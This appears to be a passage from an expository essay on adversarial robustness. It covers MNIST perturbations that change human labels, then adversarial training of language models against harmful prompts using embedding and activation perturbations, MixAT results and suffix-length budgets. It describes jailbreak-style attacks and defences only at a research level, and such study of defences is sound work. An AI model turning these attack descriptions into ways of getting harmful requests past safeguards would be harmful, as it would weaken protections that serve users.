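The 2017 objective trains a network to give every point in the ball the label of its centre. This is a mistake wherever the ball reaches an image that people would label differently. Tramèr and colleagues looked for such images on MNIST in 2020. For each of 100 test digits, their program took training digits of other classes, rotated and shifted them slightly, and used the closest match to alter the original without leaving the ball. They counted an altered image as a success when at least about 70% of human labellers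 agreed on a new label.

| Attack | Share of digits whose label changed for people |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

With 100 digits, each figure could be off by several percentage points, but even the standard perturbation budget of 0.3 is clearly too large for some digits. People's labels change well before the budget reaches 0.5, where an adversary can turn every image grey.

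One MNIST network had a certificate that, for 87% of test digits, no ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4 could alter its correct prediction. But it agreed with people on 60% of the automatically altered digits and 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed that the network would keep answering 3 even after someone had turned the 3 into a 5. Tramèr and colleagues also found that networks that were more robust in the usual sense disagreed with people more often on these images.

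A smaller ε reduces this error but leaves the network too sensitive to larger harmless changes. A better distance measure would avoid this tradeoff, but they prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as the classification task itself. Under a perfect measure, images of the same class would always be closer to each other than to images of other classes, so a new image could be classified by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

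They used MNIST because no other dataset had networks with strong robustness, and they expected the conflict to appear elsewhere as training improved. It may now be appearing on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues attributed the ceiling they predicted for robustness on that dataset to perturbed images that people also misclassify.

### Budgets for language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker can replace one token with another but can't move a token by 0.01. Searching for harmful prompts token by token takes a lot of computation, so researchers who wanted to train on such attacks adopted norm-bounded perturbations and applied them inside the model. In 2024, Sophie Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models against gradient attacks on the embeddings, which made the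 models more resistant to real adversarial prompts. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues did the same that year with perturbations of the internal activations.

For images, a person can check that a perturbation within ε hasn't changed the correct label. This justification for ε is lost when the perturbation is applied to a language model's embeddings. A perturbed embedding usually corresponds to no token, so nobody can read the perturbed request to check whether it still means the same thing. If a perturbation turns a dangerous request into a harmless one, training the model to refuse it teaches it to refuse a harmless request, and nobody can catch the mistake by inspecting the example.

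The size of ε is also hard to interpret. Suppose training makes one layer's activations ten times larger and the next layer's weights ten times smaller. The model's answers stay the same, but a perturbation of fixed length added to those activations has a tenth of its former effect. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on perturbed hidden layers in 2014, the activations grew in this way and weakened the perturbations. Rotating the activations instead of adding to them prevented this, but regularized the network less than perturbing the input did. Pixel values have a fixed range, so an image classifier can't weaken input perturbations by making its inputs larger.

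In 2025, Csaba Dékány and colleagues pointed out that training on embedding perturbations often leaves models vulnerable to real prompts. Their method, MixAT, trains on both reworded prompts and embedding perturbations. They counted a harmful request as a failure if any of their test attacks got through, and reported a failure rate below 20%, compared with more than 50% for earlier defences. Norm-bounded perturbations are used here to help generate training examples, but the evidence for robustness comes from attacks with actual text.

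Also in 2025, Shaopeng Fu and colleagues defined the attacker's budget as the number of tokens that can be appended to a prompt. Their theory, for a simplified model, suggests that training on suffixes of length proportional to √M is enough to resist suffixes of length M. Like an ℓ∞ ball, this budget is exact, and a claim of robustness within it can be refuted. The budget doesn't cover an attacker who rephrases the request.

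Research is harder without a precisely defined set of allowed perturbations. Javier Rando, Carlini, Tramèr and a colleague argued in 2025 that adversarial problems for language models are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the small-perturbation problem. They noted that progress had been slow even on that toy problem, despite its clear rules.

### What would settle the dispute?

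The stepping-stone argument can be tested directly. Researchers could train pairs of image classifiers with equal clean accuracy, using norm-bounded adversarial training for only one of each pair. They could then pay people to fool the classifiers with any change that keeps an image's content, and have independent viewers check the altered images. If the adversarially trained networks took more effort to fool, robustness to norm-bounded perturbations would carry over to more realistic attackers. Gilmer and colleagues thought that the solutions of 2018 did not carry over, but they tested one network on one dataset, and much more robust networks now exist.

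To measure how often perturbations change the correct label, people could label several thousand CIFAR-10 images under the most damaging perturbations at budgets from 4/255 to 16/255. If labels almost never changed at the standard budget of 8/255, that budget would be safe for CIFAR-10. If they changed on several per cent of images, leaderboards would need a smaller budget or a separate one for each image.

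For language models, the useful experiment is to train copies of several models with different bounds ε on perturbations to their embeddings, hold the copies' performance on ordinary requests equal, and attack each copy with written prompts adapted to it. If a larger ε reliably lowered the attackers' success across model designs, ε would be a useful setting even if it didn't correspond to a change in meaning. If the relation varied between models, researchers would have to tune ε against real prompts for each one.
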